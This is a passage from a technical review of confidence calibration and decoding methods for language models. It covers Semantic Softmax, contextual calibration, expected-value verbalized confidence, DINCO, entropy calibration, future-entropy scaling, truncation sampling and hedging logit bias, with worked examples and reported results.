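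They can still distort the confidence. If "joy" has 0.60, "sadness" 0.20 and "grief" 0.20, joy wins however one counts, but its confidence is 0.75 without "grief" and 0.60 with it. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, call this distortion renormalisation bias. Their remedy, Semantic Softmax, counts related words in three steps:

1. Take the 50 likeliest next tokens from the unrestricted distribution.
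2. Compare each token v with each label l by the cosine similarity of their output embeddings, the vectors from which the model computes logits. The weight is w(v, l) = max(0, similarity − 0.8), so tokens at or below 0.8 contribute nothing.
3. Multiply each token's probability by its weight, add up the products for each label and divide by the total for all labels:

P(l) = Σᵥ p(v) · w(v, l) / Σₗ′ Σᵥ p(v) · w(v, l′)

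A label has a similarity of 1 with itself, so its weight is 0.2. Suppose "happy" has a similarity of 0.9 with "joy", and "grief" has the same similarity with "sadness", so each synonym has a weight of 0.1. Joy then scores 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.065 and sadness scores 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.035. The confidence in joy is 0.065 / 0.100 = 0.65. Counting synonyms in full would give 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54, so the result depends on both which words qualify as synonyms and how much they count.

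Badhe and colleagues tested the method on Qwen-3-1.7B and Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. They used GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, and a subset of Civil Comments in which annotators disagreed about whether a comment was toxic. For Qwen, ECE fell from 0.574 to 0.069 on GoEmotions and from 0.482 to 0.108 on Civil Comments. For Phi, it fell from 0.395 to 0.092 on Civil Comments and reached 0.065 on GoEmotions. The other measures also improved, but by less.

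| Model and dataset | Brier score, labels only | Brier score, Semantic Softmax | AUROC, labels only | AUROC, Semantic Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GoEmotions | 0.842 | 0.591 | 0.712 | 0.763 |
| Qwen, Civil Comments | 0.571 | 0.517 | 0.784 | 0.882 |
| Phi, GoEmotions | 0.795 | 0.588 | 0.744 | 0.756 |
| Phi, Civil Comments | 0.542 | 0.498 | 0.812 | 0.835 |

The drop in ECE is less impressive than it looks because these models were often wrong and nearly always confident, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have helped. The results table has no temperature-scaling baseline for comparison. Macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy averaged over the labels, rose in all four comparisons. Temperature scaling could not have caused this, since it never changes the top label, so the synonyms seem to add information. But the Brier scores on Civil Comments remain poor.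 If that task has two labels, as the published examples suggest, giving each label 50 per cent every time would score 0.5 or better.

Varying the similarity threshold raises another doubt. With 50 tokens, ECE was 0.150 at a threshold of 0.75, 0.115 at 0.80, and 0.184 at 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The identical values from 0.85 upwards suggest that no synonyms pass the threshold, leaving ordinary renormalisation over the labels. If so, the synonyms reduced ECE by about 0.07 in this test, far less than in the main results. Badhe and colleagues chose 0.80 because it minimised ECE, so although the method needs no training, its threshold depended on labelled data.

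The paper also has small inconsistencies, such as giving Qwen's ECE on GoEmotions as 0.071 in the text and 0.069 in the table. The larger uncertainty is whether the method works on bigger models, since both models tested were small. The method also requires access to the output embeddings, which commercial services do not normally provide.

### Label bias and long labels

A model may favour one label whatever the input, and counting synonyms doesn't correct this. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) estimates the bias by giving the model a content-free input, such as "N/A", and corrects the label scores so that this input gets equal probabilities. Suppose "N/A" gets 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and a real review gets 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.39 for positive and 0.61 for negative, so the predicted label changes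 to negative.

This procedure, called contextual calibration, equalises the label probabilities on a neutral input but does not check confidence against accuracy. The main difficulty is finding an input that really is neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of judging whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the two texts match, and the model leans towards "yes". *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the unlabelled test data and averages over several draws. *Batch Calibration* estimates the bias from the average prediction over a batch of real inputs. That average also reflects how common each label is, so the correction could remove a real imbalance.

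These corrections are still used as diagnostic tools. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of faults in computer systems, applies two of them to test whether label bias explains its models' lopsided predictions.

Averaging token probabilities can also inflate the scores of labels with several tokens. Suppose a topic classifier gives "Health" a probability of 0.5 and the first token of "Society & Culture" 0.2. After "Society", the other two tokens are nearly certain, because no other label starts that way. The product of the three probabilities is about 0.2, but their geometric mean is about 0.58, which puts the less likely label ahead. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) proposes scoring only the tokens at which labels diverge. It also describes a probability tree, which renormalises among the valid continuations at each branch and multiplies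 along the path to the label. Both methods avoid rewarding a label for tokens that its earlier tokens already determine, but the tree still discards the probability the model gives to synonyms of the labels.

### The expected value of a stated percentage

The number a model writes as its verbalized confidence is only one of the numbers it might have written. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and that more than half the time it wrote 95 per cent. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports a similar concentration in three smaller models on mathematics. Fewer than 5 per cent of their responses had a confidence below 0.5, and even their wrong answers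 clustered at a few high values.

Merdjanovska and colleagues replace the written number with an expected value. If P₁(d) and P₂(d) are the probabilities of digit d in the tens and units places, then

confidence = Σ 10d · P₁(d) + Σ d · P₂(d), for d from 0 to 9

Suppose the model writes 95 as its confidence in an answer, with probabilities of 0.8 for 9 and 0.2 for 8 in the tens place, and 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0 in the units place. The expected value is 88 + 4 = 92. On another question it also writes 95, with the same units probabilities but 0.99 for 9 and 0.01 for 8 in the tens place. The expected value is then 89.9 + 4 = 93.9, so the second answer ranks higher even though the model wrote 95 for both.

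The formula treats the digits as independent, although the second depends on the first, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes in its own experiments. An exact calculation would need the distribution of the units digit after every tens digit, but most services return it only for the tens digit the model actually wrote. The error is small when the first digit is nearly certain. In the first example, it cannot exceed 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points.

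How the tokenizer splits numbers can matter more. Under this formula, the 1 that begins "100" contributes ten points instead of a hundred, so a 10 per cent chance of writing "100" lowers the result by about nine points. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) warns that a decimal score such as 3.8 takes three tokens, which makes the first token's probability a noisy guide to the score. If the tokenizer has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 100, one can apply the softmax directly to those 101 logits, as *ConfTuner* (2025) does while training models to state their confidence.

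The table shows Qwen3-32B's averages over four classification datasets. AUARC is the accuracy of the answers that remain after rejecting the least confident ones, averaged over all rejection rates. Cost is relative to predicting the label alone.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | AUARC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label token | 0.283 | 0.623 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
| Written percentage | 0.235 | 0.661 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
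| Expected value of the digits | 0.234 | 0.670 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| Two guesses, each with a percentage | 0.202 | 0.689 | 0.734 | 2.3 |
| Mean of four sampled percentages | 0.238 | 0.678 | 0.734 | 6.8 |

The expected value barely affects ECE because it usually lies close to the written number, so an overconfident model stays overconfident. But it does help users choose a threshold for rejecting answers. To reach 98 per cent accuracy on SST-2, a user would have to reject 39.7 per cent of answers using the written percentages but only 28.1 per cent using expected values. This requires no extra generation if the service returns token probabilities. Asking for two guesses gave better ECE and AUROC, but required a modest amount of extra generation.

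The comparison also depends on how one handles ties. Suppose 80 per cent of the answers share the highest confidence and 70 per cent of those are right. No threshold can separate them, so accuracy stays at 0.70 until one rejects them all. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when no answers are left. Drawing a straight line to that point gives the method an average accuracy of 0.85 over this stretch, which no threshold can achieve. Merdjanovska and colleagues use steps instead of straight lines, which lowered the score for agreement among four samples from 0.808 to 0.683 and moved it from first place to last among the five existing methods they compared. Many published AUARC values use straight lines, so they probably overstate the performance of methods with few distinct confidence levels.

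### Comparing a claim with its rivals

The expected value does not correct overconfidence because it uses only the model's judgement of one claim. A model that knows little about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60 per cent confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (ICLR 2026), attribute this to suggestibility, a model's tendency to accept any claim in the prompt when it has little information of its own. Their method, Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO), measures this tendency and corrects for it.

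DINCO usually asks whether an answer is correct and computes P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), which is itself a renormalisation over two labels. It repeats the question separately for several alternative answers that the model has generated, called distractors. If these were exhaustive and mutually exclusive, coherent confidences would add up to 1. DINCO therefore divides the confidence f(c₀) in the main claim by the total:

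normalised confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) · u(c) · d(c))

The sum covers the distractors c. The two weights come from a small classifier that predicts which claims imply or contradict each other. The uniqueness weight u(c) is one half for each of two distractors that mean the same thing, so together they count once. The contradiction weight d(c) is near 0 for a distractor that is compatible with the main claim. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to a birth year of 1980, 0.8 to 1985 and 0.7 to 1990. The total is 2.4, and the confidence in 1980 falls to 0.38. The maximum with 1 stops normalisation from raising any confidence, so it cannot correct underconfidence.

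The final score is the average of the normalised confidence and the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin include both because generating an answer and judging it often give different results. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate was also the one it rated highest only 592 times. In the same test, the total confidence over ten candidate answers tended to be higher when the model's own answer was wrong, which supported the idea of suggestibility.

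The main experiments allowed ten model calls per question, which DINCO divided between five samples and five distractors. The table gives ECE on TriviaQA for the first four models and on the harder SimpleQA for the last two.

| Model | Yes-or-no judgement | Probability of the answer text | Agreement among samples | Normalised judgement | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.236 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
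| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.104 | 0.233 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 | 0.243 | 0.065 | 0.168 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.252 | 0.303 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.263 | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.409 | 0.098 | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.088 |

DINCO has the lowest ECE for five of the six models. On Qwen3-1.7B, averaging in the agreement score gave worse calibration than normalisation alone. On the two commercial models, the probability of the answer text ranked answers slightly better than DINCO did, with AUROCs of 0.800 and 0.773 against 0.786 and 0.762. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared DINCO only with methods that fit nothing to labelled answers, so a fitted temperature might have narrowed the gap in ECE. A fitted temperature could not have raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.879 on Qwen3-8B, because rescaling a yes-or-no judgement never changes how questions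 rank.

On Qwen3-8B, agreement among 100 samples was still less well calibrated than DINCO with ten calls, even though DINCO needs only 32 per cent more computation than ten samples. DINCO needs its classifier to recognise equivalent answers. Without it, the ECE of the normalised judgement on the same model rose from 0.171 to 0.358, worse than the uncorrected 0.240. Different wordings of the same answer then count as rivals, which lowers the confidence assigned to a correct answer.

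DINCO also works for longer texts split into separate claims. On biographies written by Qwen3-8B, it had an ECE of 0.076, compared with 0.162 for agreement among samples and 0.433 for the yes-or-no judgement. DINCO is weaker without token probabilities. A version for GPT-4.1 that used only written percentages and prompted for distractors reduced ECE to 0.161, but its AUROC was 0.605, below the 0.750 for agreement among samples.

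DINCO assumes that suggestibility inflates confidence in rival claims by about the same factor. Kim and Kang provide a partial test, since they also asked models to rate answers other than the ones they had just written. The correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average than another model's wrong answer to the same question. Answers to unrelated questions received a confidence of 0.183, so the models did reject clearly irrelevant answers.

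The spelling of a correct answer had a larger effect than this. On TriviaQA, the dataset's main form of the answer received 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alias. When Kim and Kang used the alias, the wrong answer received slightly more confidence than the right one. DINCO can cancel a bias that all the candidates share, but not one that depends on how each is spelled.

### When the comparison changes sign

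All these methods need a baseline, and Kim and Kang's main experiment shows how easy it is to choose a weak one. Changing the prompt before an answer changed both its token confidence and how that signal compared with verbalized confidence. After a bare question, the absolute gap in ECE between the two signals averaged 0.304 over 20 combinations of model and dataset. Switching to the prompt that had produced the answer moved that gap by nearly as much, 0.287. For AUROC, the shift of 0.189 was larger than the gap of 0.145.

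The prompt also determined which signal had the higher average AUROC. Verbalized confidence scored higher after a bare question, and token probability scored higher after the full prompt that had produced the answer. An instruction to give only a short guess was enough to put token probability ahead by 0.019. Studies using the bare question and the full prompt would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which signal is better. The shift also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters, but it was smaller and less consistent in direction in base models.

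The effect of the answer-matching rule also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference or the reference contained it. Requiring an exact match changed the ECE gap by 0.181 after a bare question but by only 0.005 after the full prompt. The stricter rule lowers measured accuracy. After a bare question, token confidence is usually below accuracy and verbalized confidence above it, so the stricter rule makes token confidence look better calibrated and verbalized confidence look worse. After the full prompt, both are above accuracy, so the stricter rule makes both look worse.

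In 17 of the 20 combinations, which signal had the better AUROC depended on the choice among three prompts and two ways of combining token probabilities. The choice of ECE estimator mattered much less, changing the gap by at most 0.027 on average.

Confidence readings from answer letters are more stable. When Kim and Kang turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions, the average shift in ECE was 0.071, or 0.027 without Qwen3.5-9B. The temperature results on MMLU and MedMCQA, which use letters, are therefore less exposed to this problem than results on free-form answers.

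A claimed gain over token or verbalized confidence thus means little unless the study reports the full prompt, the scored string and the grading rule. Comparisons within one study are safer if every method scores the same answers under the same prompt, but they hold only for that prompt. On TriviaQA, DINCO's ECE was on average 0.077 lower than that of the answer text's probability, about a quarter of the shift Kim and Kang produced by changing the prompt. DINCO's advantage may well survive such a change, but this needs testing. Semantic Softmax and the labels-only reading use the same next-token distribution, so a difference in prompts cannot explain the improvement, though its size could change with the prompt's wording.

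Fitted corrections are just as specific to the prompt. Kim and Kang fitted post-hoc maps, which convert raw scores into calibrated ones, on token scores from one context and applied them to scores for the same answers in another. This worsened the Brier score in all 20 combinations. Isotonic regression, a flexible map that preserves order, raised it by 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 in the other, to about 0.32 in both cases, whereas reporting 50 per cent for every answer would have scored 0.25. A simpler two-parameter map did about as badly in one direction but raised the score by only 0.049 in the other.

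## Entropy over a whole passage

A confidence score needs an answer that someone can mark right or wrong. A short story or an encyclopedia article has no single correct continuation, but one can still check whether a model writes with the right amount of randomness. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, proposed comparing two averages of −log p(y), the surprise of a passage y under the model. The first average covers passages that the model samples and is its entropy. The second covers passages that people wrote and is its log loss. The model is entropy-calibrated if the two are equal:

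average of −log p(y) over the model's passages = average of −log p(y) over human passages

Both sides are usually divided by the number of tokens. A model with too much entropy becomes incoherent, and one with too little repeats itself. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) includes samples of Qwen2.5-14B continuing Wikipedia articles. At 0.55 nats per token, the model wrote a numbered list of tropical storms, and at 7.6 nats it wrote a jumble of symbols. At 2.6 nats it wrote readable prose about a television quiz show, but said the evening after 13 August was 19 August.

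### Entropy calibration and factual accuracy

As the last sample shows, a text can have the right amount of randomness and still be false. The comparison is with human writing, so if 90 per cent of what people write on a topic repeats a misconception, a model that repeats it 90 per cent of the time matches them perfectly.

Errors can also cancel, because the definition compares averages. Suppose a model has to choose between two tokens in each of nine contexts. It gives the right token a probability of 0.7 in eight of them, but only 0.1 in the ninth. Its average entropy is 0.58 nats and its average log loss is 0.57, so it is almost perfectly entropy-calibrated even though it gives the wrong token a probability of 0.9 in the ninth context. A model that gives every token the same probability is also entropy-calibrated, since its entropy and log loss both equal the logarithm of the vocabulary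 size. Entropy calibration is therefore only useful together with a low log loss.

The entropy of a passage is also separate from hedging. A passage full of "perhaps" can have low entropy if the model was nearly certain to write the word each time.

### How errors accumulate

In pretraining, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote. When it generates, it predicts from its own output, including its mistakes. An odd word produces a context unlike the training data, where the next-token distribution tends to be flatter, so more odd words follow. Entropy per token therefore rises as the passage gets longer, while log loss on human text stays level or falls slightly.

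Braverman and colleagues found that the entropy of long generations was higher than log loss on human text in all four models they tested. GPT-2's log loss on human text was 3.17 nats, equivalent to choosing among 23.7 equally likely next words, but the entropy of its long generations was 4.11 nats, equivalent to 61.2 words. The smallest increase, in another transformer, was from 28.1 to 34.7 words.

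They also proved that a very accurate model can have this fault. Suppose a model writes exactly as people do, except that at each step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. This adds only about 0.001 nats per token to its log loss on human text, but 63 per cent of its 1,000-token passages will switch to random words before the end. So a low log loss is weak evidence about the quality of long generations.

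This is consistent with the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that base models are well calibrated on factual questions. Their models answered directly in a word or a sentence, so errors had little chance to build up.

### Does scale solve the problem?

Cao and colleagues first studied a toy model that derails whenever it generates a token it saw only once in training. In human text, the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/rᵃ. With m training tokens, the chance of generating such a rare token at any step is then proportional to

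m^(1/a − 1)

The measured value of *a* is about 1 for prose and 1.5 for computer code. When *a* is 1.5, ten times as much data cuts the chance of derailing to 46 per cent of its former value. When *a* is 1.1, the same increase cuts it only to 81 per cent, because more data keeps bringing in new rare words.

They then tested 19 base models from four families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum, and solutions to programming problems. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, each starting with 128 tokens of human text, and passages could run to 1,024 tokens. The calibration error was the average entropy per token minus the average log loss. For each family and dataset, they fitted a power law relating this error to model size. An exponent of 0 means size makes no difference, and a negative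 exponent means larger models are better calibrated.

| | Prose | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |
| Prediction of the toy model | 0.09 (Wikipedia), −0.10 (stories) | −0.33 |

With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would take a model ten billion times as large. The error falls somewhat faster with size in the newer families. At their exponents, going from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters would roughly halve the error on prose and reduce it to less than a fifth on code. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer models benefit from cleaner and less varied training data, but they could not check this because only Pythia, of the four families, has public training details.

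The match between theory and experiment is encouraging, but it was tested on only three datasets. The prediction for Wikipedia is also an extrapolation, because the formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary. That is impossible when a is below 1, and the measured value of a was 0.918.

### What lower entropy costs

Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy of generated text. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 and found that similar temperatures removed the calibration error for models of different sizes. But every reduction raised the log loss on human text.

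For example, suppose people continue a sentence with word A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and the model assigns the same probabilities. Its entropy and log loss are both 0.673 nats. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31. Entropy falls to 0.617, but log loss rises to 0.692 because the model now gives too little probability to a word that people often use. The model's predictions from human text were already right. They go wrong later, when the preceding text includes the model's own mistakes, but a fixed temperature changes the distribution in both situations.

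Cao and colleagues therefore treat log loss on human text as a measure of diversity, since the loss is low only if the model gives a reasonable probability to most of what people write. Low diversity makes a model less useful when someone wants many different solutions to a problem or uses the model to produce training data.

Instruction tuning has a similar effect. In the Qwen2.5 family, it lowered entropy and raised log loss, especially in larger models, so the largest tuned models ended with too little entropy. This helps explain why assistants can write long, coherent replies although their base models accumulate errors. But the pattern with size varied across families, and in Llama 3 tuning seemed to increase the calibration error. Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in Llama 3's tokenizer configuration, so that result needs to be retested.

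Another way to judge randomness is to compare stories written from the same prompt. In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) took 500 prompts with ten human stories each and generated 100,000 stories with four models and five decoding settings. For each prompt, they measured how much the ten stories differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar, then compared the range of these values between people and models. The greatest overlap between the human and model ranges was 0.434 on a scale from 0 to 1, for Gemma-2B at temperature 0.7. Differences between decoding settings accounted for 39 to 72 per cent of the variance in diversity, depending on the model.

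Overlap did not differ significantly between the base and instruction-tuned models. This is weak evidence against the results on Qwen2.5, because the two base models and the two tuned ones came from different families. Only a comparison of the same model before and after tuning would isolate the effect.

### Temperature applied to whole sequences

Braverman and colleagues proved that applying temperature to whole passages instead of single tokens can correct entropy without raising log loss. Each passage y gets a probability proportional to p(y)^(1/τ), where τ is the temperature that minimizes log loss on human text.

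*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows with a two-token example that the two kinds of temperature give different results. In a similar example, the first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. A has only one possible continuation and B has three equally likely ones, so the four complete sequences have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2.

| First token | Original | Temperature 0.5 on each token | Temperature 0.5 on whole sequences |
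|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

Per-token temperature squares the probabilities of A (0.4) and B (0.6), which favours B even more. Whole-sequence temperature squares the probability of each complete sequence, then adds up the squares for each starting token, giving 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B. This favours A because the most likely complete sequence starts with A.

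The exact calculation requires a sum over every possible passage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible passages of 1,000 tokens. Braverman and colleagues also tried a substitute that takes less computation, adjusting each word's probability by the entropy of the word after it. On an LSTM, an older type of network, this lowered the perplexity of generated text (the equivalent number of equally likely next words) by almost 20.

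### Adjusting for future entropy

Cao and colleagues extend the look ahead to the end of the passage. Their method, future-entropy scaling, gives each candidate token v the score

score(v) = (1 + α) · log p(v) − α · H(v)

and passes the scores through a softmax. H(v) is the future entropy, the entropy of everything the adjusted model might still write after v. The weight α sets the strength of the correction, and at 0 the model is unchanged.

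Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, with future entropies of 1 and 3 nats. At a weight of 0.5, their scores are −1.54 and −2.54, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Per-token temperature would keep them equally likely at every setting because it uses only their current probabilities. The correction makes the model less likely to choose tokens that tend to lead to high entropy later, even when those tokens look normal at the time.

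The formula is a first-order approximation to whole-sequence temperature. In the example with A and B, the future entropies are 0 and log 3 = 1.10, and a weight of 1 gives 0.57 and 0.43, the same as whole-sequence temperature. The match is exact in this example because the continuations of each token are equally likely.

The procedure works backwards from the last token:

1. Choose the weight for the current position that minimizes log loss on human text.
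2. Sample many continuations with the adjusted model and measure their entropy.
3. Train predictors that estimate this future entropy from the text so far.
4. Move one position back and repeat.

Log loss cannot get worse, because each weight starts at 0 and changes only if that lowers the loss. Entropy becomes calibrated because the slope of the log loss with respect to α is zero at the minimum. This means that the sum of surprise and future entropy is the same, on average, whether a person or the model writes the next token. Replacing human tokens with the model's, one position at a time, therefore doesn't change the expected total surprise. Once the model has written every token, this total is its entropy, so the log loss equals the entropy.

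The theorem allows for imperfect predictions. If the predictors' average error is at most δ nats and the slope at each fitted weight is within ε of zero, then for passages of T tokens

|entropy − log loss| ≤ 2Tδ + Σ (1 + αₜ) ε

and log loss is no higher than before. It assumes that one can efficiently train predictors with a small error δ on new text. Cao and colleagues consider this plausible because neural networks can learn most prediction tasks, but they did not test it.

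The assumption may be harder to meet than it sounds. At 2.5 nats per token, the last 500 tokens of a passage have a total entropy of 1,250 nats. An error of 1 nat in predicting that total is below 0.1 per cent, yet the theorem would then allow a gap of 2 nats per token, almost as large as the per-token entropy. The procedure also requires a separate predictor for each position and each candidate token, or about 100 million for 1,000-token passages and a vocabulary of 100,000. Cao and colleagues present it as proof that calibration need not reduce diversity, and accept that nobody could run it as written.

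### Cheaper approximations

Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, make the idea practical by looking only a fixed number of tokens ahead. Their method, EPIC, multiplies each token's probability by exp(−α · H), where H is the entropy of those next few tokens. They fit α on held-out text or on the output of a larger model.

EPIC saves computation by using a standard sampling method that adds random noise to every logit and picks the highest total. Because the entropy penalty has known upper and lower limits, most tokens cannot have the highest total, and the decoder estimates future entropy only for the few that might. Ahmed and Singh report that a language model used as a judge preferred EPIC's stories and summaries to those from common sampling methods, and that EPIC also did better on GSM8K. They also report that EPIC's entropy was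 close to that of the underlying data.

EPIC is described as avoiding both repetition and gibberish, but with a positive α its formula always favours the token with lower future entropy, so it cannot penalize a token for leading to repetition. A positive α suits base models with too much entropy, while a tuned model with too little would need a negative one.

Another approach is to sample from the whole-sequence distribution directly. Karan and Du do this by repeatedly choosing a random point in a draft, rewriting everything after it, and accepting or rejecting the new version according to its relative probability. Given enough repetitions, the drafts follow that distribution. They used the method to improve reasoning, and reported accuracy close to that of reinforcement learning on mathematics and higher on some other tasks.

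The method may not reach its target in practice. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that at strong settings it accepted a new draft almost only when the draft was more likely than the old one, so it was moving towards the most probable text instead of sampling. A related method, which develops 64 passages in parallel and copies the promising ones, ended with only six distinct beginnings among them. Keeping the most likely partial passages at regular intervals reproduced most of the gains in accuracy.

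Talwar and colleagues focused on a whole-sequence temperature of 0.25, following earlier work on reasoning. Correcting a base model's entropy would probably need a temperature much closer to 1, where these samplers might work better. But given their results, one should measure the output's entropy rather than assume it matches that of the intended distribution.

### Truncation

Most systems use a simpler remedy. They remove unlikely tokens at every step and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three, while min-p at 0.1 keeps the first four, because its cutoff is 0.1 × 0.5 =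 0.05.

Truncation reduces the accumulation of errors by removing the rare tokens that start them. If senseless tokens have a combined probability of 1 per cent at each step, a 1,000-token passage will contain about ten of them, and the chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 23,000. Truncation can remove these tokens without estimating how the passage will continue.

Truncation can severely reduce diversity. Whenever a human writer uses a word that the rule has removed, the truncated model assigns the text a probability of zero, so its log loss is infinite. The subject of a text is often a rare word, such as a name or a technical term. A truncation rule also doesn't distinguish between an unusual word that fits and one that would derail the passage, as future entropy is meant to do.

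Some newer rules adapt to the model's uncertainty. *Top-b* (2026) keeps a band of tokens below the most likely one and widens the band when entropy is high. It reports lower and more stable entropy than top-k, top-p and min-p. Lower entropy is an improvement only if the model's entropy was too high, so showing better calibration would also require comparing the entropy with log loss on human text.

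### Sampling less when the model is unsure

Sampling from more tokens at uncertain steps makes sense when many continuations are acceptable, as in a story. Li, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sample Smart, Not Hard* that in mathematics and similar tasks, a flat distribution more often means that the model cannot identify a good continuation, so random choices mostly add mistakes. Their simplest rule, Greedy-Threshold, takes the most likely token whenever its probability is below 0.3 and samples normally otherwise.

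They based this on how often the reference solution's next token was the model's first choice, second choice and so on, at different levels of confidence. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave its first choice a probability above 0.8, that choice was correct 90.7 per cent of the time and the second choice only 3.9 per cent. A second rule, Calibrated-TopK, uses these figures to set how many tokens to keep at each level of confidence. A third, Calibrated-ε, fits a curve that estimates a token's chance of being correct from its probability, and removes tokens whose estimated chance is below 5 per cent.

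The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answers correctly when each final answer is chosen by a vote over 32 sampled answers. EDT raises the temperature as entropy grows, and ε-sampling removes every token with a probability below 0.05.

| Sampling rule | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Big-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 38.6 | 17.3 | 16.2 |
| Top-p | 43.6 | 18.1 | 25.9 |
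| Min-p | 46.6 | 18.6 | 31.7 |
| EDT | 46.7 | 18.4 | 31.7 |
| ε-sampling | 46.7 | 18.3 | 31.6 |
| Greedy-Threshold | 40.6 | 18.2 | 19.4 |
| Calibrated-TopK | 47.1 | 18.7 | 31.6 |
| Calibrated-ε | 47.1 | 18.6 | 32.0 |

Most of the gain comes from removing unlikely tokens by almost any method. Calibrated-ε barely improves on ε-sampling. This is unsurprising because its fitted curve rises steadily with probability, so a cutoff on estimated correctness is also a fixed cutoff on probability. EDT's good result is hard to reconcile with the argument, because EDT allows more randomness at uncertain steps. The result suggests that reducing randomness overall matters more than where it is reduced.

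Greedy-Threshold alone had a smaller effect. On GSM8K it added 2.0 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 2.4 for the 1.5-billion one, but made almost no difference at 3 billion. On the AIME mathematics competitions, it raised GPT-OSS-20B's share of correct samples from 48.7 to 55.2 per cent on the 2024 problems and from 56.1 to 59.9 per cent on the 2025 problems. The accuracy of a vote among 32 samples hardly changed.

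Other researchers recommend exploring more at uncertain steps. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) argues that high entropy means more tokens are worth trying, and *Entropy-Tree* (2026) branches at high-entropy tokens and reports better accuracy and calibration over multiple samples. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because branching follows several continuations from the uncertain step, which can be useful even if picking one at random, as ordinary sampling does, is not.

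The choice also affects confidence measured by agreement among samples. With Greedy-Threshold, the number of different answers among 32 samples fell from 15.1 to 13.3 on the 2024 AIME problems. If samples agree more often, confidence rises for wrong answers as well as right ones. This could help base models that reason step by step on GSM8K, which Nakkiran and colleagues found underconfident, but it could make an overconfident assistant more so. Li and colleagues measured accuracy and the number of different answers but not how well calibrated the agreement was, so the effect on calibration is unknown.

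## Biasing the words that express doubt

A decoder can make a model's text more random without making it sound less certain. If a model states guesses as confidently as facts, a more direct remedy is to raise the logits of words such as "perhaps" and "possibly". Many commercial services and open-source programs let users do this by supplying a list of tokens with a fixed bias for each. However, the bias is the same whether or not the model can answer the question.

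### What a fixed bias does at one position

Let h be the total probability of all hedging tokens at one position in a reply. Adding b to their logits multiplies each of their terms in the softmax by exp(b) and leaves the other terms alone, so the new total is

h′ = h · exp(b) / (h · exp(b) + 1 − h)

and the log-odds of a hedge become

log(h′ / (1 − h′)) = log(h / (1 − h)) + b

The bias thus adds b to the log-odds of hedging in every context. It does not change the relative odds of any two hedging words, or of any two non-hedging words.

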